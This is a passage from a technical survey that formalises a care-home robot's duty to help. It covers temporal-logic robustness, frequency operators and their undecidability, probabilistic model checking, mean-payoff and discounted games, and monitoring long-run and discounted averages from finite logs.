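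This long formula also has the same robustness as C³. The robustness of each clause is the lowest of its three margins, and "or" takes the highest of these values. The clause with the three largest margins has the highest robustness, which is the third largest margin overall.

In support of their claim, the authors compare a signal that is positive for 10 time units between times 0 and 20 with one that is positive for 15. They argue that no STL formula is certain to hold for the first and fail for the second, but the same construction gives one. The interval contains 21 steps, so there are 54,264 ways to choose 15 of them. Joining the corresponding clauses with "or" gives a formula that is true of every signal with 15 positive steps and false of every signal with 10. Its negation is therefore certain to hold for the first signal and fail for the second.

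In discrete time, the operator C only makes formulas shorter, as counting does in LTL. Spelled out this way, the microgrid's limit at the 1.7 level would need about 10⁷⁹ clauses. Cleverer formulas would be shorter, though hardly as easy to read as one operator. Silvetti and colleagues similarly claim that STL cannot require a condition to hold for half of an interval. The construction does not refute this claim, because they use continuous time, where no finite list covers all the ways to fill half an interval.

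Another way to count in STL is to change the signal. In *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates*, Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2021) introduce predicates for the total of a signal over a window, such as the distance a vehicle has travelled in the last ten seconds. They note that ordinary STL can express such totals given the running total as an extra signal.

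The home could do the same with a rate. Let *r* be the share of the last ten weeks in which the robot gave at least an hour of help. The predicate r ≥ 0.3 has a robustness of r − 0.3, which is 0.6 if the robot gave that much help in nine of the weeks, 0 if it did so in three and −0.3 if it did so in none. This robustness does measure frequency, because the home calculated the frequency first and used it as the signal.

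### Units, surpluses and merit

A margin depends on the unit of measurement. If the home logs minutes instead of hours, an empty week scores −60 instead of −1. This changes nothing important for a single signal, but a minimum over several signals compares numbers in different units. Mehdipour and colleagues ran a fault search on a simulated car that had to keep its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute and its speed below 100. The car broke both limits, but its robustness depended only on the engine, because the engine's excess was the larger number. A home that required both an hour of company and ten small favours a week would also compare hours with favours. Scaling the signals first removes the units, but someone must still decide how many favours correspond to an hour.

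The home must also choose the window. An hour of help that spans midnight on Sunday puts half an hour into each week, and both weeks may then fall short. A minimum of 52 hours a year avoids this problem but allows the robot to give all its help in January.

Totals and plain averages let a surplus in one week make up for neglect in another. Ten hours of help in the first week satisfy a requirement of ten hours in ten weeks, even if nobody gets any help in the other nine. The operator C prevents this, because extra hours in one week can't make another week good. But it also gives no extra credit for large acts of help. A week in which the robot sits up for several nights with a dying resident counts as one good week, and so does a week in which it spends an hour picking up glasses. Taking the sizes of the margins into account doesn't fix this, because hours measure neither urgency nor benefit.

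High robustness is therefore poor evidence of merit. A robot with a robustness of 4 could lose more hours than one with a robustness of 1 before missing its target, which is useful to know if its battery is ageing. But a robot that takes an hour to find a pair of glasses logs more hours than one that finds them in five minutes, so it has higher robustness for the same help.

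## Which of these requirements can be model-checked?

Once a home has chosen a requirement, it will want to know whether its robot is going to meet it. What a program can tell the home in advance depends on the formalism, and also on exactly what the home wants to know. Take the robot whose battery may run low after it helps, which costs it a step for charging, and suppose that someone needs help at every step. The home requires G^0.6 help, which here means helping on at least 60% of all steps, including those spent charging. This gives rise to four different problems:

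- **Satisfiability.** Is there any trace, from any system, that satisfies the formula? There is, since a robot could help at every step.
- **Model checking.** Does every run of this model satisfy the formula? No, because the robot might always refuse.
- **Probability.** Suppose the robot always helps when it can, and the battery runs low with probability 0.2 each time. The model is then a Markov chain. The robot helps on 5/6 of the steps in the long run, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1.
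- **Winning a game.** Can the robot satisfy the formula whatever the battery does? No. If the battery runs low after every act of help, the robot can help on at most half of the steps.

An MDP lies between the last two, since the battery runs low at random but the robot's strategy is still open.

A problem is decidable if some program correctly answers every instance in finite time. All four problems are decidable for LTL, but adding certain frequency operators makes all four undecidable.

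### How counting causes undecidability

The proofs use Minsky machines, which are simple programs with two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or let the program continue only if the counter is at zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it reaches its final instruction. So if a logic can describe a successful run of any given machine, the logic's satisfiability problem is also undecidable.

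LTL can describe most of such a run. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* writes the counters as rows of symbols, so the values 2 and 1 become two squares and a circle. White symbols show the counters before an instruction, and grey symbols show them afterwards. The trace then repeats the new values in white for the next instruction. An LTL formula can require the instructions to come in a permitted order and forbid grey squares after a successful test that the first counter is zero. It cannot require the number of symbols to carry over correctly from one row to the next, because the rows can have any length.

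The frequency until can do this. Suppose that the labels *a* and *b* never hold together and that *end* holds only once. The formula

(a U^0.5 end) ∧ (b U^0.5 end)

requires *a* to hold on at least half of the positions before *end*, and *b* as well. Each must then hold on exactly half of them, so there are equally many of both. With *a* for white squares and *b* for grey ones, the formula checks that a counter has kept its value. When an instruction adds 1, the proof counts the instruction itself as an extra white symbol, so there must be one more grey symbol to match it.

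One difficulty is that a frequency until can end at any suitable position, which might let a trace with errors satisfy the formula. The proof therefore measures every stretch up to a mark that occurs only once, near the end of the run. If white and grey balance from the last instruction to that mark, and also from the second-last instruction to that mark, they must balance in between. Working backwards in this way covers every step. (Bollig and colleagues' original proof of 2012 contained a flaw, which Paul Gastin noticed and the erratum repairs.)

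Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn show that much less is enough, using only "eventually" and the past majority operator PM on finite traces. They write Half φ for the conjunction of PM φ and PM ¬φ, which means that φ held at exactly half of the earlier positions. Half φ can be true only at even-numbered positions, because an odd number of earlier positions cannot be split in half.

The construction first forces two labels, *white* and *shadow*, to alternate. It requires position 0 to be white, every position to have exactly one of the labels, and the formula G(white ↔ Half white) to hold. Half white is false at position 1, so that position must be a shadow. Before position 2, one of the two positions is white, so position 2 must be white, and so on. Each shadow directly follows its white position, which recovers part of what the "next" operator does.

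Equal counts then provide the test for zero. Suppose increments of a counter appear only on white positions and decrements only on shadows. Before an even position *p*, there are *p*/2 positions of each kind. The number of white positions with an increment, plus the number of shadows without a decrement, is

p/2 + increments − decrements.

This is half of *p* exactly when the counter is at zero, so Half can express the test.

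If satisfiability is undecidable for a logic, so is checking its formulas against finite models or Markov chains. A finite model can allow every possible trace, and deciding whether one of its traces satisfies a formula is then the same as deciding satisfiability. A Markov chain can choose labels at random and stop with a small probability at each step, so every finite trace has some chance of occurring. A program that could decide whether a formula has a probability above zero in this chain could therefore decide satisfiability. Forejt and Krčál also note that the undecidability of the earlier frequency logics carries over to probabilistic systems.

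These results apply to whole logics, so a particular formula may still be easy to check. Bollig and colleagues obtained a decidable fragment by limiting how operators may be nested, and Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn obtained another by restricting negation in front of the percentage operators. The second fragment includes F(end ∧ P≥30% help), the requirement that the robot's rate of helping be at least 30% when the record closes.

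A checker can decide whether every run of a finite model meets the requirement on the running rate by searching for a run that violates it. It adds 7 for each act of help, subtracts 3 for each refusal, and looks for a path on which the total falls below zero, which happens exactly when the rate of help falls below 30%. Standard shortest-path algorithms find either the lowest total or a cycle that lowers the total each time round.

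### Computing a frequency in a Markov chain

The operator G^p is easier to handle because it cannot compare two counts exactly. A difference of one does not change a long-run frequency. Forejt and Krčál describe an earlier, similar logic for which satisfiability and model checking are both decidable. The method uses nondeterministic automata, which guess how the trace will continue. Probabilistic verification needs deterministic automata, so Forejt and Krčál had to find another method for Markov chains.

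Suppose the robot's day follows this chain:

| State | Next state | Share of time in the long run | Probability that *need → X help* holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | need (0.5) or idle (0.5) | 10/17 | 1 |
| need | help (0.4) or idle (0.6) | 5/17 | 0.4 |
| help | idle (1) | 2/17 | 1 |

The home wants to know the probability of G^0.8(need → X help). The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It finds each set of states that the chain can never leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. Here the three states form one such set.
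2. It computes the share of time that the chain spends in each state of the set. The robot enters *need* half as often as it is in *idle*, and enters *help* after 40% of needs. The shares are therefore in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.2, which gives the fractions in the table.
3. It picks a frequency operator with no other frequency operator inside it, and computes the probability that the formula inside holds from each state. The "if" formula holds automatically in *idle* and *help*, and with probability 0.4 in *need*.
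4. It averages these probabilities, weighted by the shares of time: 10/17 × 1 + 5/17 × 0.4 + 2/17 × 1 = 14/17, or about 0.82.
5. It compares the result with the threshold. Since 0.82 is above 0.8, it attaches a new label α to every state in the set.
6. It replaces G^0.8(need → X help) with F α, which is true of a run that ever reaches a state labelled α.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 6 until no frequency operators remain and then uses an ordinary LTL checker. In this example, F α has probability 1. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.8, no state would receive the label and the probability would be 0.

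Intermediate probabilities arise when a chain can end up in different sets. Suppose one robot in ten is faulty and never helps anyone. A faulty robot alternates between *idle* and *need*, spending 2/3 of its time in *idle*, so the "if" formula has a frequency of 2/3. Only the states of the working robot receive the label α, so a robot chosen at random satisfies the requirement with probability 0.9.

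The algorithm looks obvious, but proving it correct takes more care because the usual law of large numbers assumes independent events. Here, the truth of a formula at one position can depend on its truth at another. For instance, if "eventually help" is true at step 50, it must also be true at step 20. Forejt and Krčál use a version of the law for events whose correlation decreases with distance. The algorithm checks only one LTL formula for each frequency operator, plus the final one, so its complexity is the same as for LTL.

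The working robot passes with a frequency of 0.82 although it meets only 40% of the needs, which is the vacuity problem of the "if" formula. The conditional frequency is no harder to compute. The chain spends 5/17 of its steps in *need*, and 2/17 of its steps are needs followed by help. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.4, and almost every run converges to this ratio. A home with a target of 0.3 can therefore check the conditional formula with the same tools.

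MDPs are harder. Forejt and Krčál compute the best achievable probability only for formulas in which every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to single labels, so a minimum of 0.3 is not covered. However, if the requirement is just a minimum average of numbers attached to the states, they cite a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether some strategy meets it with probability 1, even when combined with a condition such as GF review. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which computer scientists usually consider tractable.

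### Averages on graphs

Whether a finite graph meets a mean-payoff target depends on its cycles. In a graph with *n* states, any path consists of complete cycles plus at most *n* − 1 other steps, which do not affect the long-run average. The lowest long-run average of any run is therefore the lowest average of any reachable cycle, known as the minimum cycle mean.

Suppose the robot's program never lets it refuse more than twice in a row. A model needs only three states, for zero, one and two refusals since the last act of help. With the earlier payoffs of 0.7 and −0.3, the average must be at least 0. The cycles are:

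- help: average 0.7
- refuse, help: average 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2
- refuse, refuse, help: average 0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.03

The minimum is above zero, so every run meets the target. If the program allowed a third refusal, it would have a new cycle with a total of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and a robot that kept repeating it would miss the target. The shortest-path algorithms that handle the running rate can also detect a cycle with a negative total, so the checker does not have to list the cycles.

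The stricter conditions for limiting neglect can be even easier to check. With ordinary needs of equal size, a running balance with a cap of 3 and a floor of −3 moves in steps of a tenth, so it has only 61 possible values. The checker can add the balance to each state of the model, giving at most 183 states for this robot, and then search for a way to fall below the floor. It can check the direct window condition similarly by storing a limited part of the record. Both conditions then become ordinary safety properties, which a checker can handle in all four problems. Checking takes more computation as the cap or window length grows, and weights of very different sizes increase the number of possible balances.

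### Averages against an adversary

In a mean-payoff game, one player chooses the next step in some states and an opponent chooses it in the others. The first player tries to maximize the long-run average, and the opponent tries to minimize it. In the home example, the opponent represents everything the robot does not control, such as the battery and the timing of needs.

Each player can play optimally by always making the same choice in the same state, so a winning strategy is short enough to write down. Once it is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, and a program can quickly check whether the strategy wins by computing the minimum cycle mean of the remaining graph. Finding the strategy is harder, but both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked this way, so the problem is in both NP and coNP.

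*A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) summarises the best known running times. For a game with *n* states, *m* transitions and whole-number payoffs of at most *W* in absolute value, one algorithm runs in time on the order of n × m × W × log W. This is fast when the payoffs are small, like the robot's 7 and −3. Even a hospital trip with a weight of 60 raises *W* only to 420. The algorithm is slow when payoffs have many digits, because each added digit multiplies *W* by ten.

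As of March 2026, no known deterministic algorithm ran in less than exponential time for all payoffs. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra call the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm a "famous open problem". They prove that one would follow from a polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that generalises linear programming. According to Ohlmann, nearly all the known algorithms compute energy values, which for the robot correspond to how far the running balance might have to fall below its starting point.

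LTL requirements lead to a related game, the parity game, in which each state has a number and the winner depends on whether the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. A simple reduction turns parity games into mean-payoff games. Parity games can be solved in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial, but Bodirsky and colleagues report evidence that the methods for doing so do not extend to mean-payoff games.

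van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, goes further and presents an algorithm for parity games with a running time of the order of n² × (n + m). If the algorithm is correct, parity games are solvable in polynomial time. That would not settle mean-payoff games, because the known reduction goes in the other direction.

### Combining averages with temporal formulas

A household may want a robot to meet a required average and also obey an LTL formula, such as one that requires it to answer every alarm. These requirements must be checked together. The robot could answer every alarm by waiting beside the alarm panel, or give a lot of everyday help by touring the bedrooms, but perhaps no single strategy does both.

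Najib studies this combination in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*). An ATL* formula can state that a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees a temporal property whatever the other agents do. In the extended logic, that strategy must also keep one or more lower averages above given minimums. The checker builds an automaton for the temporal formula, combines it with the model, and solves a game with parity and mean-payoff conditions.

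Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete when the requirement sets a minimum for one average. The time needed may grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* may be a power of the input size, and no algorithm can avoid such growth in general. Plain ATL* already has this complexity, so adding a single average does not raise the worst-case complexity. The same bound holds for several averages, such as one for each resident, if the agents' strategies have finite memory. Najib leaves the problem open for strategies that may use the entire history.

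Dropping the temporal formula makes the problem much easier. Deciding whether a group of agents can guarantee several averages is then coNP-complete, whether their memory is finite or infinite. The complexity is also lower than for full ATL* if the temporal formulas are restricted to GR(1), a simpler fragment whose formulas require certain events to recur forever if certain others do.

Running sums are much harder to model-check than long-run averages. If LTL could compare the current value of a sum with a constant, model checking would be undecidable, because two sums could serve as the counters of a Minsky machine. The model would contain the machine's instructions, each with a payoff of 1, −1 or 0 for each counter. The formula would require both sums to stay at zero or above, to equal zero at every successful zero test, and eventually to reach the final instruction. Some run of the model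 would satisfy this formula exactly when the machine can finish, which is undecidable in general.

The home can still check that one balance never falls below a floor. The difficulty comes from combining sums freely with temporal operators. Long-run averages avoid it because a single increment does not change them, just as it does not affect whether a G^p formula holds.

Averaging the values of formulas can also lead to undecidability. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn mention an average-LTL, which averages over the future and is undecidable. Almagor and colleagues found that combining the average of just two formulas with a single discounting function makes some problems undecidable. In computation tree logic (CTL), however, model checking takes polynomial time even with both discounting and weighted averages. CTL evaluates each subformula in a state of the model, whereas LTL evaluates it along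 a whole trace, so an LTL formula can relate distant events in more ways.

### Discounted requirements

Almagor and colleagues can check whether the value of a discounting LTL formula reaches a given threshold in every run. The formula can take infinitely many values, but events far enough in the future stop affecting the result, so only finitely many distinctions matter for a fixed threshold.

With weights of 0.9ⁱ and a threshold of 0.3, GF_η help allows a wait of at most eleven steps. The checker needs to count only up to twelve, because every wait of twelve steps or more fails. In general, the method translates the formula and threshold into a finite automaton and combines it with the model, as for ordinary LTL. For exponential weights like these, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula, as it is for LTL, so the memory needed grows polynomially with that size.

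A minimum discounted sum is also easy to check on a finite graph. The lowest value from any state is the lowest, over all possible next steps, of the immediate payoff plus λ times the lowest value from the next state. Solving these equations gives the worst run. For the robot that never refuses more than twice in a row, the worst run repeats two refusals and one act of help. With λ = 0.9, its discounted average is

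0.1 × 0.81 ÷ (1 − 0.729) ≈ 0.299.

This robot just misses a target of 0.3, although its long-run rate is never below 1/3.

In a game, the equations take the lowest value where the opponent chooses and the highest where the robot chooses. Again, each player can make the same choice every time in a given state, so discounted games also belong to NP and coNP.

Solving a set of linear equations gives the expected discounted sum in a Markov chain, but a home would rather know the probability that the sum reaches its target. One approach is to examine only the first *n* steps, since later steps can change a discounted average of ones and zeros by at most λⁿ. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability, but the bounds may never meet. Suppose the target is 0.271 and the robot has a 20% chance of helping exactly three times and then breaking down for good, which gives a discounted average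 of exactly 0.271. However many steps the checker examines, these bounds alone don't show whether the average will end up at the target or above it.

Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) close this gap by computing the probability of hitting the target exactly. They take the discounted sum from every position of the record onwards. For the robot that breaks down, these sums are 2.71, 1.9, 1 and then 0 for ever, so there are only four values. Other records produce infinitely many values, but in any finite Markov chain, the records that do so and also hit the target have a total probability of zero. A finite automaton can recognise the records that hit the target with finitely many values. For records of ones and zeros with λ = 9/10 and a target sum of 3, it has on the order of a hundred states. The checker combines this automaton with the chain and computes the probability as it would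 for LTL.

The version without probabilities is surprisingly difficult. In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Boker and Henzinger (2025) ask whether some infinite sequence of two given weights has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target, where the weights, target and discount factor are all rational. They solve this problem for finite sequences, for infinite sequences that end in a repeating pattern, and for every discount factor of at least 1/2.

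The care home's factor of 0.9 falls within the solved range. At this factor, a record of ones and zeros can have any discounted average between 0 and 1. The robot can reach any such target with a greedy rule, helping whenever doing so would not take the total above the target. To reach exactly 0.3, it helps at its first three opportunities, then at the 13th and the 48th, and continues by the same rule.

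This solution fails when a model restricts the possible records. If the robot could help only at every seventh step, each available step would have 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times the weight of the previous one, which is below 1/2. Boker and Henzinger give a similar example in which every second entry must be zero.

Bertrand and colleagues described the general problem as open in September 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics. None of the three results in theoretical computer science that Fortnow singles out concerns discounted sums or mean-payoff games. But the release contained many more results, so it matters when a problem in this area was described as open.

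A duty to help does not require the robot to hit a number exactly, but Bertrand and colleagues list several more natural problems that are at least as hard as the exact one. These include checking several discounted objectives at once in an MDP, which a household might need to do if it set separate discounted targets for Anna and Ben.

The problem also affects discounted-sum automata, which assign a discounted total to each trace they read and may have several runs on the same trace. An algorithm that could always decide whether an automaton keeps every infinite trace within a given bound would also solve the target discounted-sum problem. Boker and Henzinger solve several comparison problems for finite traces, provided that all of an automaton's runs on a trace give the same total.

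### Signals with a fixed horizon

An STL formula with bounded intervals depends on only a limited part of the signal. The home's requirement G_[0,42] C³_[0,9](h ≥ 1) covers exactly 52 weeks. If the model has finitely many states, each with a fixed number of hours, and time advances in whole weeks, the checker only has to consider finitely many runs. It doesn't have to list each run, because to check each new week it only needs to store which of the last nine weeks met the minimum.

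Suppose the robot gives two hours of help in a normal week and none in a busy one, and its program never allows more than two busy weeks in a row. The worst ten-week stretch contains seven busy weeks and three normal ones, so every run satisfies the formula. The checker can find the lowest robustness by raising the minimum until some run violates the formula. Every run satisfies it with a minimum of two hours, but not with any higher minimum, so the lowest robustness is one hour.

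Models with real-valued quantities, such as the robot's position or battery charge, have infinitely many states. Removing the time limit can then make even simple questions undecidable. Boker and Henzinger mention systems in which a point moves according to one of several linear rules, depending on where it is. In two or more dimensions, no program can always decide whether such a point will ever reach a given target. With a fixed number of steps, a program can calculate where the point goes. When a model is too complex to check exactly, a practical alternative is to search for faults, as with a car simulator, but finding no violation does not prove that there is none.

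The table gives the position for each kind of requirement. The second column concerns all runs unless it states otherwise.

| Requirement | Runs of a finite model | Probability in a Markov chain | Guarantee against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | computable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full logic with frequency until, or with past majority and F | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
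| LTL with G^p | decidable | computable, same complexity as LTL | a mean-payoff game if the requirement is G^p of a single label |
| One mean payoff | polynomial time, by minimum cycle mean | computable in polynomial time | in NP and coNP; no polynomial-time algorithm known in March 2026 |
| LTL with several mean payoffs | decidable | computable | 2EXPTIME-complete with finite memory; open in 2026 with unlimited memory |
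| Capped balance or direct window | search of a larger finite model | computable | safety game on a larger finite model |
| LTL with running sums | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Discounted sum of at least *t* | polynomial time | computable to any chosen precision | in NP and coNP |
| Discounted sum of exactly *t* | whether some run achieves it: open in September 2026 | computable; time depends on the size of the numbers | open in general; solved for finite-memory strategies |
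| Discounting LTL with a threshold | PSPACE-complete for exponential weights | computable where the formula sets a maximum wait | partly solved |
| Bounded STL in discrete time | finite search | computable | finite game |

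## What can a monitor conclude from a finite record?

A model checker needs a model of the robot. A care home that bought its robot from a supplier may not have one, but it does have the robot's log. If the log is finished, the home can score it by counting. If the robot is still working, a definite verdict has to hold for every way the log might continue, and for some requirements no finite log can support such a verdict.

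### Scoring a finished record

The undecidability results for frequency logics concern the search for a trace among infinitely many candidates. A monitor is given a finite trace, so it avoids this problem. It can evaluate the innermost parts of a formula at every position, then the parts that contain them, up to the whole formula. For P≥30% help, it needs two counters, one for opportunities and one for acts of help. For the frequency until, it may have to compare every pair of positions. This is slower but still routine, since five years at a hundred opportunities a day make only 182,500 entries.

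A long-run average is defined only for infinite traces, so a finite record doesn't have one. The home has to use the overall helping rate instead, which depends on when the record ends. For the robot with doubling blocks, this rate is 0.67 after 127 opportunities and 0.33 after 255.

In *QuAK*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) scored simulated drone flights with a running average. QuAK is a software tool for quantitative automata, which attach a number to each step of a trace and combine these numbers into one value. Here the number was the distance between consecutive acceleration commands, so a low average meant smooth control. Erratic flights scored 12.83 and 15.97 under two levels of random disturbance, and smoothed versions of the same flights scored 0.15 and 0.82. The smoothed flights also used much less energy, but the one that scored 0.15 used more than the one that scored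 0.82 (3.40 against 2.42), so the score was only a rough guide to energy use.

### Why no record settles a long-run average

A monitor cannot tell from any finite record of help and refusals whether the robot's long-run helping rate will be at least 0.3. Whatever the record, the rate will be 1 if the robot helps at every later opportunity and 0 if it refuses every time.

The argument works for the lower average, the upper average and G^0.3 help. It also works for the conditional frequency, as long as needs may keep arising. A monitor would have to return "unknown" both after ten years without a single act of help and after ten perfect years.

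On a common definition, a property is monitorable if every finite record has some continuation that would produce a definite verdict. A minimum long-run rate is not monitorable, because no finite record produces a verdict. The same is true of GF help, and of the window conditions that apply only from some point on or leave the window length open.

Knowledge of the robot can support a conclusion about the long-run rate of help. If the supplier guarantees that the program never refuses more than twice in a row, that rate is at least 1/3. But the home is then relying on a model of the robot, and the log is useful only for checking the guarantee.

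### Safety and liveness for numbers

The counterpart of a safety property is a liveness property, which no finite record can show to be violated. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extended both ideas from verdicts to numerical values. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) developed the theory further and applied it to automata. Both papers describe an imaginary "ghost monitor" that reads a trace step by step and keeps the set of all values the property could still take. For values on an ordinary number scale, the definitions are as follows.

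- A property is **safe** if, whenever the claim "the value is at least v" is false, some finite record already rules it out.
- It is **co-safe** if the same holds for every false claim of the form "the value is at most v".
- It is **live** if every trace whose value is below the maximum has some false claim "the value is at least v" that no finite record rules out. **Co-live** is the mirror image.

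A robot's lowest running balance is safe, because once it has fallen to −3.2, no later help can raise it to −3. The longest run of refusals is co-safe, because after nine refusals in a row it can never be eight or fewer. The long-run helping rate is both live and co-live, because every value from 0 to 1 is still possible after any finite record. A discounted sum is both safe and co-safe.

Boker and colleagues prove that, on an ordinary number scale, a property is safe exactly when every minimum value set for it defines a safety property in the usual sense. The home can therefore tell from the classification whether a monitor could ever report that the robot missed a minimum.

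Some properties are neither safe nor live. Suppose the robot's arm can never be repaired once it breaks, and the robot can then only keep residents company. The home scores company at 0.5 and all other help at 1, and takes the long-run average. Any average from 0 to 1 is possible while the arm works, but once it breaks, the average can be at most 0.5. A monitor can then report that a target of 0.6 is out of reach, but it still cannot determine whether a target of 0.3 will be met.

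Every quantitative property is the minimum of a safe property and a live one. In this example, the safe part is the highest value still possible given the events of the run, which is 1 if the arm never breaks and 0.5 if it does. The live part is the long-run average, except that it is 1 when the average equals the safe part. If the arm breaks and the robot's long-run average is 0.3, the safe part is 0.5 and the live part is 0.3, so the minimum is 0.3. A monitor can track the safe part exactly but can't establish anything definite about the live part.

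For each state of a deterministic automaton, the tool QuAK computes the lowest and highest values that any continuation could achieve. As the monitor reads the log, it moves through these states and reports the two values for the current one. For the robot's long-run average, it would report 0 and 1 until the arm broke, then 0 and 0.5.

QuAK can also check in advance whether an automaton is safe or live, but this can be slow for long-run averages. Chalupa and colleagues tested a related check, which asks whether an automaton gives every trace the same value, on 1,000 random automata with up to 100 states. Many runs reached the 100-second time limit. In 2024 QuAK did not yet support discounted sums.

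Allowing a margin of error does not make a long-run average checkable from a finite record. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç call a property α-safe if a monitor can reject every false minimum that is off by at least α. For a long-run helping rate, α would have to be 1, the full range of the rate. If a property is both safe and co-safe, however, a monitor with finitely many states can approximate it to any precision the home chooses.

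### Monitoring a discounted sum

In a discounted sum, future opportunities carry only a limited share of the weight, so each observation narrows the range of possible values. With a factor of 0.9 and the ten entries 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 so far, the discounted average could still end anywhere from 0.20 (if the robot never helps again) to 0.55 (if it always helps). After 44 observations, the range is less than 0.01 wide, because all later opportunities together carry only 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097 of the weight.

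Whether this is enough for a verdict depends on how close the value is to the target. Henzinger and colleagues prove that no fixed waiting time guarantees an exact verdict on every trace. For example, an exact monitor never reaches a verdict on the record that the greedy rule brings to exactly 0.3, because at every point the robot could still miss the target by never helping again or exceed it by always helping.

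Tolerating small errors ensures that the monitor can always decide. With a tolerance of 0.005, the verdict "true" means the discounted average is at least 0.295, and "false" means it is at most 0.305. Either verdict is acceptable for values in between. The monitor then decides by the 44th observation. Halving the tolerance adds six or seven observations to that limit. Raising the discount factor instead adds many more, bringing the limit to 459 observations at a factor of 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

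Henzinger and colleagues also allow sums over past events, with older events discounted. A home that installs a monitor on a robot already in service does not know what happened before the log began. Those unknown events affect the sum less as the log grows, but later events give no information about them. For a sum over past events only, the monitor therefore reaches a verdict on a given moment immediately or never.

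### How much the monitor must remember

If the home wants a discounted average checked from every opportunity onwards, the monitor has to track many overlapping sums, with a separate running total for each undecided opportunity. When a new entry arrives, the monitor adds it to every total with the appropriate weight, calculates the range of values each total could still reach, and closes the totals it can decide. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.005, it needs at most 43 totals at once.

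A monitor cannot, in general, save memory by combining the totals. For every number k, Henzinger and colleagues construct a requirement that a monitor restricted to linear updates can track with k stored numbers but not with k − 1. The proof uses the fact that k − 1 linear combinations cannot determine k independent inputs. Two different records can therefore leave the monitor with the same stored numbers, and the construction ensures that only one of them violates the requirement.

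This lower bound assumes that inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a fraction of an hour. For a record of ones and zeros, the monitor can store the last 44 entries, which takes only 44 bits even though there are 2^44 possible states.

In experiments, the monitors used less memory than the bound allows. One test used power readings from Google data centres, with a discount factor of 0.9 in both directions. For most verdicts, the monitor used fewer than 60% of the available totals, and it never used more than 80%. Another test recorded whether an image classifier was right or wrong on each of 10,000 handwritten digits as the experimenters added increasing noise. The monitor checked whether the discounted accuracy stayed at 0.96 or above. As the accuracy fell further below 0.96, the monitor reached its verdicts sooner and needed fewer totals. A robot's record of help has the same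 form, so clear neglect should also be quicker to detect than a rate close to the target.

### Judging a tendency from its results

The log records what the robot did, and some of that may be luck. Suppose the robot helps at each opportunity with a probability that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The statistical version of the monitor estimates the discounted average of these probabilities. This is closer to a measure of the robot's policy, which Kant's law governs, although residents may care more about the help they actually received.

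The method assumes only that each payoff lies within a known range. It does not require the opportunities to be independent or the robot's tendency to stay constant. This generality makes the margin of error large. For a record of ones and zeros, and a 5% chance of error on a single verdict, the margin on the discounted average from one opportunity onwards is eventually

- ±0.31 with a factor of 0.9
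- ±0.10 with a factor of 0.99
- ±0.03 with a factor of 0.999.

Waiting longer does not reduce these margins, because later opportunities have too little weight to average out chance variation in the early ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, this bound could not establish that the average probability was below 0.3 even if the record contained only refusals. Bounds that use the observed variation can be tighter. But for payoffs that vary over a continuous range, Henzinger and colleagues show that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. The margin for a plain average does shrink with more opportunities. By the same kind of bound, it is about ±0.14 after 100 and ±0.04 after 1,000.

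A 5% chance of error can apply to the verdict at a time fixed in advance, to one opportunity whenever the monitor decides to stop, or to all the verdicts in a run. Henzinger and colleagues compared these guarantees on 1,000 simulated runs of 600 steps each, with an error probability of 1%. The underlying mean changed every 150 steps, from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.4. The monitor had to decide whether the discounted average, with a factor of 0.95 in both directions, lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

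| Guarantee covers | Steps that received a verdict | Average delay in steps | Runs with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict at a fixed time | 92% | 21 | 0.2% |
| One step, at any stopping time | 88% | 24 | 0 |
| The whole run | 66% | 33 | 0 |

For the first row, the experimenters let the monitor stop whenever it could give a verdict, but only as a demonstration, because that guarantee does not cover stopping this way. A supervisor who reads the log daily and may act on any entry needs the guarantee for the whole run, and has to accept that the monitor gives no verdict on a third of the steps.

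### Fairness monitors

Monitoring algorithmic fairness is the closest existing practice to monitoring a duty to help. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires a system to accept applicants from different groups at similar rates. In the discounted version, each group's rate is the discounted number of acceptances divided by the discounted number of requests. If we treat acceptances as acts of help and requests as needs, this rate is a discounted conditional frequency, and a home could use it to compare Anna's rate with Ben's.

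Henzinger and colleagues monitored demographic parity in the decisions of a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records. The discount factor was 0.95 in both directions, and the difference between the two groups' rates had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. They tried two ways of discounting. One reduces the weight of distant events at every time step, and the other does so only at steps with an event of the relevant kind.

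The second way suits beneficence better, since a quiet night should not make yesterday's refusals count for less. But it needed considerably more memory, and it has no maximum waiting time because the next relevant event may be arbitrarily far off. Under either method, a single decision can change a group's rate a great deal when the group has made very few recent requests, because the denominator is then close to zero.

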